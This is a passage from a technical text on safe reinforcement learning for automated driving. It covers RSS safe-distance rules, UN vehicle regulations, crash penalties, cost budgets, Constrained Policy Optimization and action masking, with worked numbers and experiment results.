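or zero if the result is negative. The table takes the terms one at a time for two cars at 30 m/s. The parameter values are illustrative: a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds, acceleration a_acc of 2 m/s², and braking rates b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

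| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | the rear car travels on at its present speed before it responds | 15.0 m |
| ½ a_acc ρ² | it may even be accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) | it then brakes from its new, higher speed, at no less than b_min | 80.1 m |
| − v_f² / (2 b_max) | the front car brakes as hard as b_max and still covers some road | −56.25 m |
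| d_min | | 39.1 m |

More than half of the 39 metres comes from the difference in braking between the two cars. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 19 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pair the formula with a rule they call the proper response. Once the distance falls below d_min, the rear car may move in any way for ρ seconds, as long as it doesn't accelerate harder than a_acc. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the distance is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction over time. A collision can only happen after the distance has become unsafe, and every unsafe period ends in either a safe distance or a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion, and confirms that the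 rules for following in a lane prevent collisions and are optimal.

RSS treats sideways distance the same way. In the worst case, both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then both correct, and RSS requires a small margin between them at the end. For two cars driving straight, with sideways acceleration and correction both at 1 m/s² and the same half-second response, the required distance is that margin plus half a metre. This is the clearance missing from the lane-change calculation.

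Two cars are in danger only if both their lengthwise and their sideways distances are unsafe, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. A car that comes up behind another has to brake. If two cars are side by side and one drifts across, the drifting car has to steer back, and neither has to slow down. The software can check the surrounding cars one pair at a time and then apply the strictest resulting limit on acceleration, which keeps the computation small. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never contradict each other. If they had also required a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue could have had to brake and accelerate at the same time.

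### Without blame, but not without crashes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car following RSS will not cause an accident, and that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules. They do not promise that the car will never crash. Their example is a car on a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. It cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it could avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. RSS also requires a car to dodge another driver's mistake when it can do so without causing a second accident.

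How useful this is depends on the parameters. If the front car in the table brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 45 metres. The rear car started 39 metres behind and can need 95 metres to stop, so it can hit the front car at up to 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) even though it followed all the rules. Under the same rules, the front driver responded improperly because she braked harder than b_max, whatever her reason, though a court might well disagree.

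A larger b_max would cover more real drivers but require a longer safe distance. At 10 m/s², the distance grows from 39 to 50 metres. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still and keep 95 metres away, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow like that. They want regulators to set the values, which seems right because physics alone cannot determine them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

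### Numbers in the regulations

Regulators have set some of the values. Under a 1958 international agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicles that meet common United Nations rules. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) covers steering equipment. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive without the driver's input on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

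Regulation 157 at first allowed automated lane-keeping systems to drive at up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves when they have to bring the car to a safe stop. The regulation also applies the sensor-range limit from the braking criterion. Within the legal limit, the manufacturer declares a maximum speed based on how far ahead the sensors can detect, and the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates.

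Up to 60 km/h the regulation also fixes a following distance: the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Lorries and buses need up to 2.4 seconds. Above 60 km/h, the national rules of the country apply. For two cars that are both doing 60 km/h, the three approaches give very different distances:

| Rule | Smallest gap at 60 km/h |
|---|---|
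| Braking criterion of De Cooman and colleagues, with a 5 m minimum | 5.0 m |
| RSS, with the parameter values used above | 17.2 m |
| United Nations Regulation 157 | 26.7 m |

An agent could therefore respect a hard constraint at every step of training and still follow the car ahead more closely than the law allows. A designer who wants to certify the car would add the legal following distance as another limit and apply whichever is stricter.

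Some numbers in the regulation limit the manufacturer's duty rather than the car's actions. When another vehicle cuts in at a steady, lower speed, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v_rel is the speed difference in m/s. Multiplying by v_rel gives the corresponding distance, which allows for 0.35 seconds at the current speed difference followed by braking at 6 m/s². For a difference of 10 m/s, this distance is 11.8 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the system must still try to reduce the risk, but a collision doesn't automatically count as a failure. The regulation's general rule, that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", has the same form as RSS.

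For lane changes, the car should aim to add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the curve of the road already produces. Even with perfectly timed steering, crossing a 3.5-metre lane within that limit takes 3.7 seconds, during which a car doing 30 m/s covers 112 metres. The car also must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². It must allow that driver at least 0.4 seconds before the braking starts, and still leave a gap of one second's travel at its own speed. In the earlier case of a car at 25 m/s and another approaching at 28, this requires a starting gap of 27.7 metres. The instant-reaction criterion requires only 18 metres, while a one-second reaction time raises the requirement to 46. The regulation is looser than the latter because it doesn't cover the case where the car brakes hard just after moving over.

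The regulation requires a more cautious assumption about traffic beyond the sensors' range. If the sensors detect nobody behind in the other lane, the system must assume that a vehicle is just out of range and approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car that wants to pull out at 80 km/h therefore needs a rear sensor range of about 113 metres, compared with 51 metres at 130 km/h.

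A newer set of UN rules, for cars that drive themselves without a human on standby, takes another approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the draft regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

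This regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe it as relying more on that argument, on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer largely defines what that means. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this level. They could do so by comparison with a reference driver model or by describing the behaviour itself.

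A further proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. The regulation's table of following distances would then not directly bind cars with those systems. Manufacturers would have to choose a response time, a braking rate and a minimum gap, and defend them to the approval authority.

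## Penalties in the reward and budgets for expected cost

Once software can compute a safe speed or a minimum gap, the easiest way to teach an agent to respect it is to subtract points from the reward whenever the car breaks the limit. The rewards used for GT Sophy and Gigaflow penalise crashes in the same way. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer instead sets a budget for the expected number of crashes, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that budget. Both methods are soft constraints, so neither stops the car from carrying out an unsafe action.

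### How large a penalty must be

An agent that maximises expected return weighs a crash by its probability. Suppose overtaking gains 1 point and ends in a crash once in 10,000 tries, while staying in lane gains nothing and never causes a crash. A crash penalty of 1,000 points reduces the expected return from overtaking by only 0.1 points, to about 0.9, so the agent learns to overtake. The penalty must reach about 10,000 points before overtaking stops being worthwhile. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the crash probability, and designers rarely know either number in advance.

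Some research uses far smaller penalties. In *SAFER* (2026), which trains a planner in the driving simulator MetaDrive, the planner loses one point for touching another vehicle, and the episode continues. With that penalty, a manoeuvre that gains a tenth of a point increases the expected reward as long as it causes contact less than once in ten tries.

The obvious answer is to make the penalty enormous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why this fails. They consider a return R that equals −r with probability p, when there is an accident, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. To keep accidents as rare as p, the penalty r must be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, then satisfies

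Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

In the overtaking example, a penalty of 20,000, twice the break-even value, makes the average return from overtaking −1, so the agent should stop overtaking. But the variance of the return is about 0.0001 × 20,000² = 40,000, so the training program has to detect an average of −1 in samples with a standard deviation of 200.

A batch of 1,000 overtakes has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case each overtake appears to be worth +1. A single crash lowers the batch average to −19. Most updates therefore push the policy towards overtaking, and an occasional one pushes it much harder the other way. Estimating the average to within about half a point takes 160,000 overtakes, including about 16 crashes.

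The problem grows as crashes become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accident probability of one in a billion. A penalty at twice the break-even value would then be two billion points, and the same precision would take 16 billion tries. Any algorithm needs a billion tries on average to see a single accident.

The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, a typical return for the situation, so that the network learns only from the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this just shifts the noise to the baseline estimate, because the program must estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents.

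This argument applies mainly to agents that already drive well, because an agent early in training crashes often enough for a modest penalty to give it a clear signal. Designers can also penalise near misses, which are much more common than crashes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 50 points for a collision and also subtracts points whenever the car is within 2 metres of another vehicle. This makes the signal much less noisy, but the agent now trades progress against distance from other vehicles, and the designer has to guess how many points a metre of clearance is worth.

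A badly chosen penalty weight can ruin the training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated very high safety costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

### Letting the training program set the penalty

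A CMDP separates the two quantities. Alongside the reward, each step has a cost, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that has a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first because its return is higher. With a cost budget of 8, only the second is allowed.

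Most algorithms solve the problem through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is a number that cannot be negative. The policy tries to make L large. After each batch of driving, the program also updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĵ_C − d))

Here Ĵ_C is the average cost that the program measured in the batch. Say that the budget is one crash per hundred episodes, so d = 0.01, that λ is 40 and that η is 500. One cycle then runs as follows:

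1. The policy drives 1,000 episodes and crashes 30 times, so Ĵ_C = 0.03.
2. The multiplier rises by 500 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 10, to 50.
3. The program improves the policy with each crash now costing 50 points instead of 40.

In the next 1,000 episodes, the more careful policy crashes only 6 times. The measured cost of 0.006 is below the budget, so the update lowers the multiplier by 2, to 48, which reduces the penalty for each crash.

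In step 3, the program scores each action by subtracting λ times its cost advantage from its reward advantage. These advantages are how much more cost or reward the action led to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8 scores 1.4 when λ is 2, so the policy will choose it more often. When λ is 4, the action scores −0.2, so the policy will choose it less often.

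The multiplier is therefore a crash penalty that the program sets automatically. This removes the guesswork that spoiled the four-legged robot's training, but the noise remains. If the budget is one crash in a million episodes, most batches contain no crash, and the multiplier gradually falls until one occurs.

### What a budget permits

A budget of one crash per hundred episodes allows 10,000 crashes over a million journeys. The budget also does not limit how the crashes are distributed. If one kind of junction appears in 1% of episodes, a policy that crashes there every time and nowhere else is within budget.

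Discounting can loosen the limit further. Achiam and colleagues discount costs the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash half a minute into the journey, at step 300, counts as only 0.05 of a crash. A policy could crash at that point in one episode out of five and still meet a budget of 0.01.

Meeting a budget of zero would effectively be a hard guarantee, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of exactly zero means that crashes have zero probability. But with this budget the multiplier can never fall, since no batch can have a cost below zero, and each crash raises it permanently. Programs usually cap the multiplier, and once it reaches the cap, the method is a fixed penalty again. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a budget of zero collisions for a group of simulated agents and notes that the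 cap limits the multiplier's influence. Testing also cannot confirm a zero crash rate, since a policy that completes 1,000 episodes without a crash could still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

Some designers also express physical limits this way. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) derives limits on how fast a car may rotate and how far it may slide sideways, then imposes them as average costs over a recent stretch of driving. A car can still lose its grip in a single moment, even if its average over the previous few seconds was within the limits.

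One alternative is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of going over budget instead of the expected cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which is not about cars, points out that a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether each request stays within its budget. A chance constraint comes closer, but like any probabilistic guarantee, it allows some violations.

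### Constrained Policy Optimization

The multiplier rises only after the agent goes over budget, so policies during training can break the constraint even if the final one meets it. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training.

CPO checks the budget before each update. The program would like to know what the new policy will cost, but that policy hasn't driven yet. It therefore estimates the cost from the states that the old policy π_k visited, and it chooses the new policy π that maximises the expected reward advantage subject to two conditions:

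J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_C is the cost advantage of the new policy's actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions, and δ is a small upper limit on that difference. The step has to be short because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. If no policy within this limit meets the budget, CPO's update only reduces the cost, without regard to reward.

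Even if the program solves this problem perfectly, the new policy may exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has on average in any state. Take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and let the new policy raise the expected number of crashes by 0.01 in the worst state. The permitted excess is then 14 crashes per episode. If an episode ends at the first crash, its cost cannot exceed 1, so with these values the bound guarantees nothing.

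The practical algorithm also uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, and estimates both from a limited sample of driving. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. In most of their experiments, the cost also included a learned prediction of whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

CPO does much better in practice than its worst-case bound. In two tasks with a simple moving point, it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the multiplier method, with the same kind of updates, often overshot or undershot it. When the four-legged robot learned to run, after about 350 updates, its cost spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point within its limit but greatly reduced its reward. None of these tasks involved a car. Even a perfect version of CPO would only keep the average cost within budget.

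### Budgets in simulated traffic

Driving agents can exceed a cost budget even on average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents with two continuous controls in MetaDrive, using PPO with a multiplier and a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. They trained several policies for a million steps in each of three settings, which had progressively denser traffic and larger maps, and tested every policy on 50 episodes.

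| Setting | Episodes above 25 | Episodes above 100 | Average cost is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% | 15.0 |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 27.7 |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% | 33.5 |

The last column follows from the other two, because no episode can have a negative cost. On the easy setting, the agents may have met their budget on average even though nearly one episode in five exceeded it. On the other two settings, their average cost also exceeded the budget.

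Timing is part of the problem, because in these simulators the cost appears only when the car hits something, and the multiplier changes once every 20,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming tried to provide earlier warnings with CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a description such as a car about to crash. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hard setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easy one. In a separate racing task, the image scores did not rise before collisions.

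Their racing results also show that an agent can keep its costs low without driving well. None of the policies completed even the first stage of the track in 1,000 test episodes, and the policies with the lowest costs were mostly those that moved the least.

A similar effect appears at junctions without traffic lights, where Li, Yu and colleagues compared several methods. Their agents chose acceleration and steering from continuous ranges. An episode ended in a violation if the car crashed or broke a traffic rule, and in a timeout if it made too little progress. The last column gives results for left turns in denser traffic than the agents trained in.

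| Method | Reached the goal | Timed out | Violation | Violation, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with penalties only | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 23.1% |
| Risk-sensitive learning with a safety filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

The multiplier cut violations by 9 percentage points but increased timeouts by almost 10, so the cars reached their goal no more often than before. Much of the improvement came from cars that stopped before reaching their goal, which is still safer than crashing. The size of the reduction in violations is also uncertain, because the violation rate of the penalty-only agents had a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

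### Looking a few steps ahead

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the cost signal more immediate. Their long-term constraint is an ordinary cost budget. For the short-term constraint, they trained an extra network to check whether a five-step stretch stays within a set of safe states, defined by rules on speed, heading and time to collision. Each constraint has its own multiplier. The agents controlled steering and acceleration in MetaDrive, and each collision or lane departure cost one unit. The agents trained on 20 maps, and the results below come from 20 others. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO.

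| Method | Reached the destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a cost limit | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

This is a large improvement in driving performance over the plain multiplier. The improvement in safety is less clear, since the costs of the two best methods vary by about one unit between groups of tests. A cost of 1.31 also means an average of more than one collision or lane departure per journey. Cars can make these errors and still reach their destination. In 50 separate runs through intersections, every car with both constraints arrived, but the average cost was 0.64.

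The short-term constraint is closer to a hard limit because it applies to particular states rather than a whole journey. But it is still added to training as a penalty, and it depends on a learned assessment that can be wrong. When the network rates a stretch of driving as unsafe, the multiplier discourages similar driving in later updates, but nothing stops the car from driving that stretch.

Hu and colleagues report that the cost of PPO without a cost limit stayed above 10 per episode throughout training. They plot lower costs for their own method, which settled quickly, but do not report how many crashes occurred before it settled.

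### Adjusting the risk to the passenger

A budget lets the designer set the agent's caution with a single number. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) bases this number on the user's risk preference. The software combines a risk level between 0 and 100% with the traffic density, using rules such as a small budget for a conservative user in dense traffic, and produces a budget between 0 and 0.1. A risk level of 45% in fairly light traffic gives 0.0595. The agent incurs costs for collisions, risky situations and pointless manoeuvres. It chooses from a discrete set of five manoeuvres twice a second, and a conventional controller steers the car.

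After training in medium traffic, each agent attempted 400 merges at each of three traffic densities. With a multiplier, the average cost was about half as high as without one (0.23 against 0.44 in dense traffic). Crashes fell from about 9 to about 5 in 1,200 merges, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In medium traffic, the agent with the multiplier had an average cost of 0.13, which is above the loosest limit the rules can set, although strictly speaking the limit applies to discounted cost.

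The full system also replaces manoeuvres it predicts to be unsafe. This reduced the average cost to 0.02 at all three densities, but the number of crashes stayed at about 5. Ordinary PPO, with neither a budget nor replacement, had equally low costs and about 12 crashes.

Letting users choose the setting is reasonable for comfort, and perhaps for how long to wait for a gap. It is harder to defend for collisions, because other drivers on the motorway share the risk but have no say in the setting.

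### Learning from the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive methods change what the agent maximises. In the method of Li, Yu and colleagues, the critic estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. The actor then maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst 25% of outcomes.

In the overtaking example, crashes make up 1 in 10,000 of all outcomes but 1 in 2,500 of the worst quarter. The penalty needed to deter overtaking therefore falls from about 10,000 to about 2,500. This reduction is useful, but it is only equivalent to multiplying the crash probability by four. Using the worst tenth of outcomes instead would lower the penalty to about 1,000.

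The critic's estimates may also fail to reflect very rare crashes. The critic describes the distribution of returns with 32 values. If these are evenly spaced quantiles, only the worst 1.6% of outcomes fall below the lowest one. A crash that happens in 0.01% of cases would therefore hardly change the estimate, however large the penalty. This kind of risk-sensitive learning suits bad outcomes that happen once every few dozen tries, such as a driver failing to give way.

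The low violation rate in the junction experiment is also partly due to the safety filter that corrected the agent's actions, but the table does not separate the two contributions. A version of SAC that learned the distribution of returns but had no filter still ended 14.6% of its episodes in a violation.

### Where soft methods belong

Soft methods need no model of the dynamics, so the designer only has to recognise a bad event after it happens, which is far easier than predicting which actions will lead to it. Soft methods can therefore cover behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a formula for safe actions, such as not making other drivers brake unnecessarily.

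Budgets for expected cost are also the right tool when a requirement concerns an average. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a vehicle's average power use, with a multiplier that adjusts the penalty on energy use to suit each vehicle and task. A hard cap on power at every moment would forbid short bursts that the battery can easily supply. The average also matters for a car's fuel use, journey time and most aspects of comfort. One harsh brake application in an hour is acceptable, so a budget can express the requirement exactly.

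To prevent collisions, a designer can combine a soft penalty with a hard limit. The policy learns from the penalty to avoid situations in which the limit would have to intervene. For instance, the designer can apply a small penalty each time a safety filter changes an action. The limit covers cases that occur too rarely in training for the policy to learn from them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew this conclusion from their variance argument in 2016. They let the network learn only what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then searches for the trajectory that best fits these desires. It must keep the car on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. They demonstrated the system on a simulated merge in which streams of cars cross from both sides, but published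 no crash rates.

Their planner looks only one second ahead, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop from the 16 m/s they assume for the merge. The hard constraints therefore do not rule out Derajić's case of an obstacle just beyond the planning horizon.

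## Letting the policy choose only from a safe range

In action masking, software first computes the set of safe driving actions, and the policy then chooses only from that set, much as chess software chooses only from legal moves.

Masks are standard for agents that choose from a finite list of actions, and they also speed up learning. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains that without a mask, training keeps lowering the probability of an action that is invalid in most states. Because the network represents different states in similar ways, the probability also falls in the few states where the action is valid, and this decline can be exponential. In dense traffic, training might suppress pulling out to overtake in the same way, because it is usually unsafe but occasionally the right thing to do.

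For continuous speed and steering, which have no such list, the software instead fits the network's whole output range into the safe range.

### From a network output to a safe speed

De Cooman and colleagues do this in three steps, which the software repeats at every decision:

1. The network, which ends in a tanh layer, outputs a number u between −1 and 1. The exploration noise has its tails cut off, so u stays in that interval during training too.
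2. A separate routine applies the braking criterion to the surrounding traffic and returns a lower limit a_L and an upper limit a_U.
3. A rescaling function converts u into an action between the two limits.

The simplest rescaling function is linear:

a = a_L + (a_U − a_L) (u + 1) / 2

In the earlier example of a leader 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s, the highest safe speed was 26.5 m/s. With a lower limit of zero, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.75 × 26.5, or 19.9 m/s. An output of 1 becomes 26.5 m/s, the highest speed the policy can request. If another car cuts in and the limit drops to 22 m/s, an output of 0.5 becomes 16.5 m/s.

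The linear map has no fixed point, which can be awkward. Take the earlier car with an open lane to its left, whose safe positions run from 1.35 metres right of its lane's centre to 4.35 metres left of it. An output of zero would place the car in the middle of that interval, 1.5 metres left of centre and 65 centimetres over the lane marking. The piecewise linear map avoids this by tying an output of zero to a chosen anchor a₀:

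a = a₀ + (a₀ − a_L) u, if u is negative

a = a₀ + (a_U − a₀) u, otherwise

If the anchor is the lane's centre, an output of zero keeps the car there and an output of 0.5 moves it 2.2 metres to the left. However, the designer must make sure that the anchor is safe in every state, which the linear map does not require.

### Why the learning algorithm can stay the same

Both maps are one-to-one as long as the limits differ and any anchor lies strictly between them. Each safe action then corresponds to exactly one output, so the policy can still reach all of them. Clipping can turn different outputs into the same action. If the software cut requests for 27 and 30 m/s down to 26.5, the critic would receive the same action for both.

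De Cooman and colleagues store the output u in the agent's memory, not the rescaled action, and train the critic on u. The learning algorithm then treats the rescaling as part of the car. If T gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a, the agent learns in a world with the transition function

T̃(s′ | s, u) = T(s′ | s, a(u, s))

The limits depend only on the current state, so the next state still depends only on the current state and the policy's output. The problem therefore remains a Markov decision process, and algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can train on it with their usual updates. The best policy they could find is also the best policy that respects the limits.

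The map stops being one-to-one when the safe range shrinks to a single value, as it does when the car is 25 metres from a wall and must brake fully. Every policy output then gives the same action, which does no harm because only one action is safe.

The agent has to learn what its outputs mean as the limits change. When De Cooman and colleagues used limits to help an agent balance a pendulum, the agent earned more reward at first but did not finish learning any sooner. They attribute the lack of speedup to this extra learning.

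A policy trained this way also cannot drive without its limits, since the software needs a range to convert an output of 0.5 into a speed. Masked agents that choose from a finite list of actions have a related weakness, because training with a mask does little to teach the network which actions are valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression* adds a second training task, predicting which actions are valid, after which the agent can work without a mask but performs about 2% worse. If the mask enforces a safety limit, though, removing it would also remove the safety guarantee.

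### The motorway experiment

De Cooman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane motorway. The agent's reward included penalties for following too closely, driving too slowly, drifting from the lane's centre, failing to keep right and crashing. The team trained two masked agents, one with each map, and an unmasked agent that learned only from the penalties. They trained each agent with ten random seeds.

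The masked agents never crashed during training. The unmasked agents crashed often early on and never completely stopped. The masked agents converged after about 200,000 steps, compared with 800,000 for the unmasked agents, and ended with a higher reward.

The absence of crashes is limited evidence of safety because the limits assume instant reactions and equal brakes, and the other cars in the simulator follow fixed, deterministic rules. The experiment confirms that the mask works when traffic fits its assumptions, but does not test the mask when those assumptions fail. The simulator is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The faster learning is the more useful result, although it partly reflects the traffic knowledge the designers built into the limits.

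In a simpler task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the limits were rules of thumb, such as firing the main engine when the craft falls too fast. Far fewer landings failed, but some still ended in a crash. A mask guarantees only that the action stays within the limits, so it can't prevent a crash that the limits allow.

### A safe range of accelerations

SECRM-2D, the controller that Shi and colleagues designed, masks acceleration instead of speed. Its network outputs two numbers between −3 and 3. The software maps the first, x, onto the range from full braking, −b, to the highest safe acceleration in the present traffic, a_U:

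a = −b + (a_U + b) (x + 3) / 6

The second number selects a left lane change if it is below −1, a right lane change if it is 1 or above, and staying in lane otherwise. The minimum-gap rules for lane changes still apply.

The map is biased towards braking. If the car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², an output of zero gives the midpoint of that range, which is braking at 1.5 m/s². This may be one reason why the agent often stood still early in training. Mapping zero to zero acceleration instead would not always help, because coasting is sometimes unsafe.

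If even full braking would leave the car above its safe speed, the software allows only full braking. The range therefore always contains at least one action, but in this case that action is not provably safe.

Shi and colleagues tested the controller in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a closed loop and a model of a motorway junction near Toronto. The table shows crash rates for the controller, an agent trained by PPO with collision penalties, and a rule-based driver that always travels at the highest safe speed.

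| Test | SECRM-2D | PPO with penalties | Rule-based driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, normal traffic | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Loop, emergency braking | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Junction, overtaking in tight traffic | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| Junction, emergency braking | 0% | 24% | 12% |
| Junction, merging | 0% | 23% | 14% |

The last column is puzzling because the rule-based driver uses the same speed limit and similar lane-change rules. If these limits alone prevented crashes, it should not have crashed either. SUMO's own rules handled the driver's compulsory lane changes, such as those towards an exit, which may explain some of the crashes. But this hardly explains the crashes in the junction's braking test, where traffic left no room to overtake.

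The tests are also short. Each loop test covers 30 runs of 5,000 steps, or about four hours of driving, so the argument that the controller is safe depends mainly on the derivation of its limits. That derivation requires accurate values for the other vehicles' reaction times and braking rates, which the simulator supplied.

Allowing more time for reactions slowed the car only modestly. In tight traffic, it averaged 21.3 m/s when the limits allowed a tenth of a second each for it and the driver behind to react. The average fell to 20.4 m/s with a full second for the driver behind, and to 19.2 m/s with a second for both. The car also missed its route in 15% of the tight overtaking tests and failed to merge in 13% of the merging tests.

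### When the limits depend on each other

Rescaling each control separately produces a rectangular safe set, which cannot match the friction circle. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to non-rectangular safe sets with three methods. All three require the safe set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

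The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action. It then shrinks the action's distance from the centre by the ratio between the edge of the safe set and the edge of the full range along that line:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe / λ_full) (a − c)

Here c is the centre, and the two λ are the distances from it to the edges of the full range and the safe range. Suppose the tyres can produce 8 m/s² in total, and the network may request up to 8 m/s² both for braking or accelerating and for turning. If it requests 6 m/s² of braking and 6 m/s² of turning, the edge of the full range in that direction is 11.3 m/s² from the centre, and the edge of the safe circle is 8 m/s² from it. The ratio is 0.71, so the car brakes and turns at 4.2 m/s² each, which together use 6 m/s² of grip. The mask would also shrink a request for 4 m/s² of each, which was already safe, because the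 map has to stay one-to-one.

The generator mask works with zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes that designers build from a centre and a set of line segments, the generators. The network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each generator, β, and the software computes

a = c + Gβ

where the columns of the matrix G are the generators. A regular octagon needs four, so the network would output four numbers to control braking and turning. The largest octagon inside the friction circle covers 90% of its area, and the mask gives up the rest. Several sets of outputs can produce the same action, so this map is usually not one-to-one, and Stolz and colleagues derive a new update rule for PPO to account for that.

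The distributional mask leaves the network's bell curve where it is, sets the probability to zero outside the safe set, and scales up what remains. This is the closest equivalent to deleting moves from a list. Drawing an action from an irregular piece of a bell curve is slow because the software starts from a safe action and takes a random walk inside the set, and the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of controls.

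| Mask | Safe set it needs | Training time for a walking robot, relative to no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | convex, with a centre and edge that the software can compute | 2.7 times |
| Generator | a zonotope with a fixed number of generators | 1.6 times |
| Distributional | convex | about 170 times |

The robot had six controls and a safe set that never changed. When the set changes at every step, computing it can take longer than applying the mask. In the simplest of the four test tasks, training took less than three minutes without a mask and 42 to 97 minutes with one.

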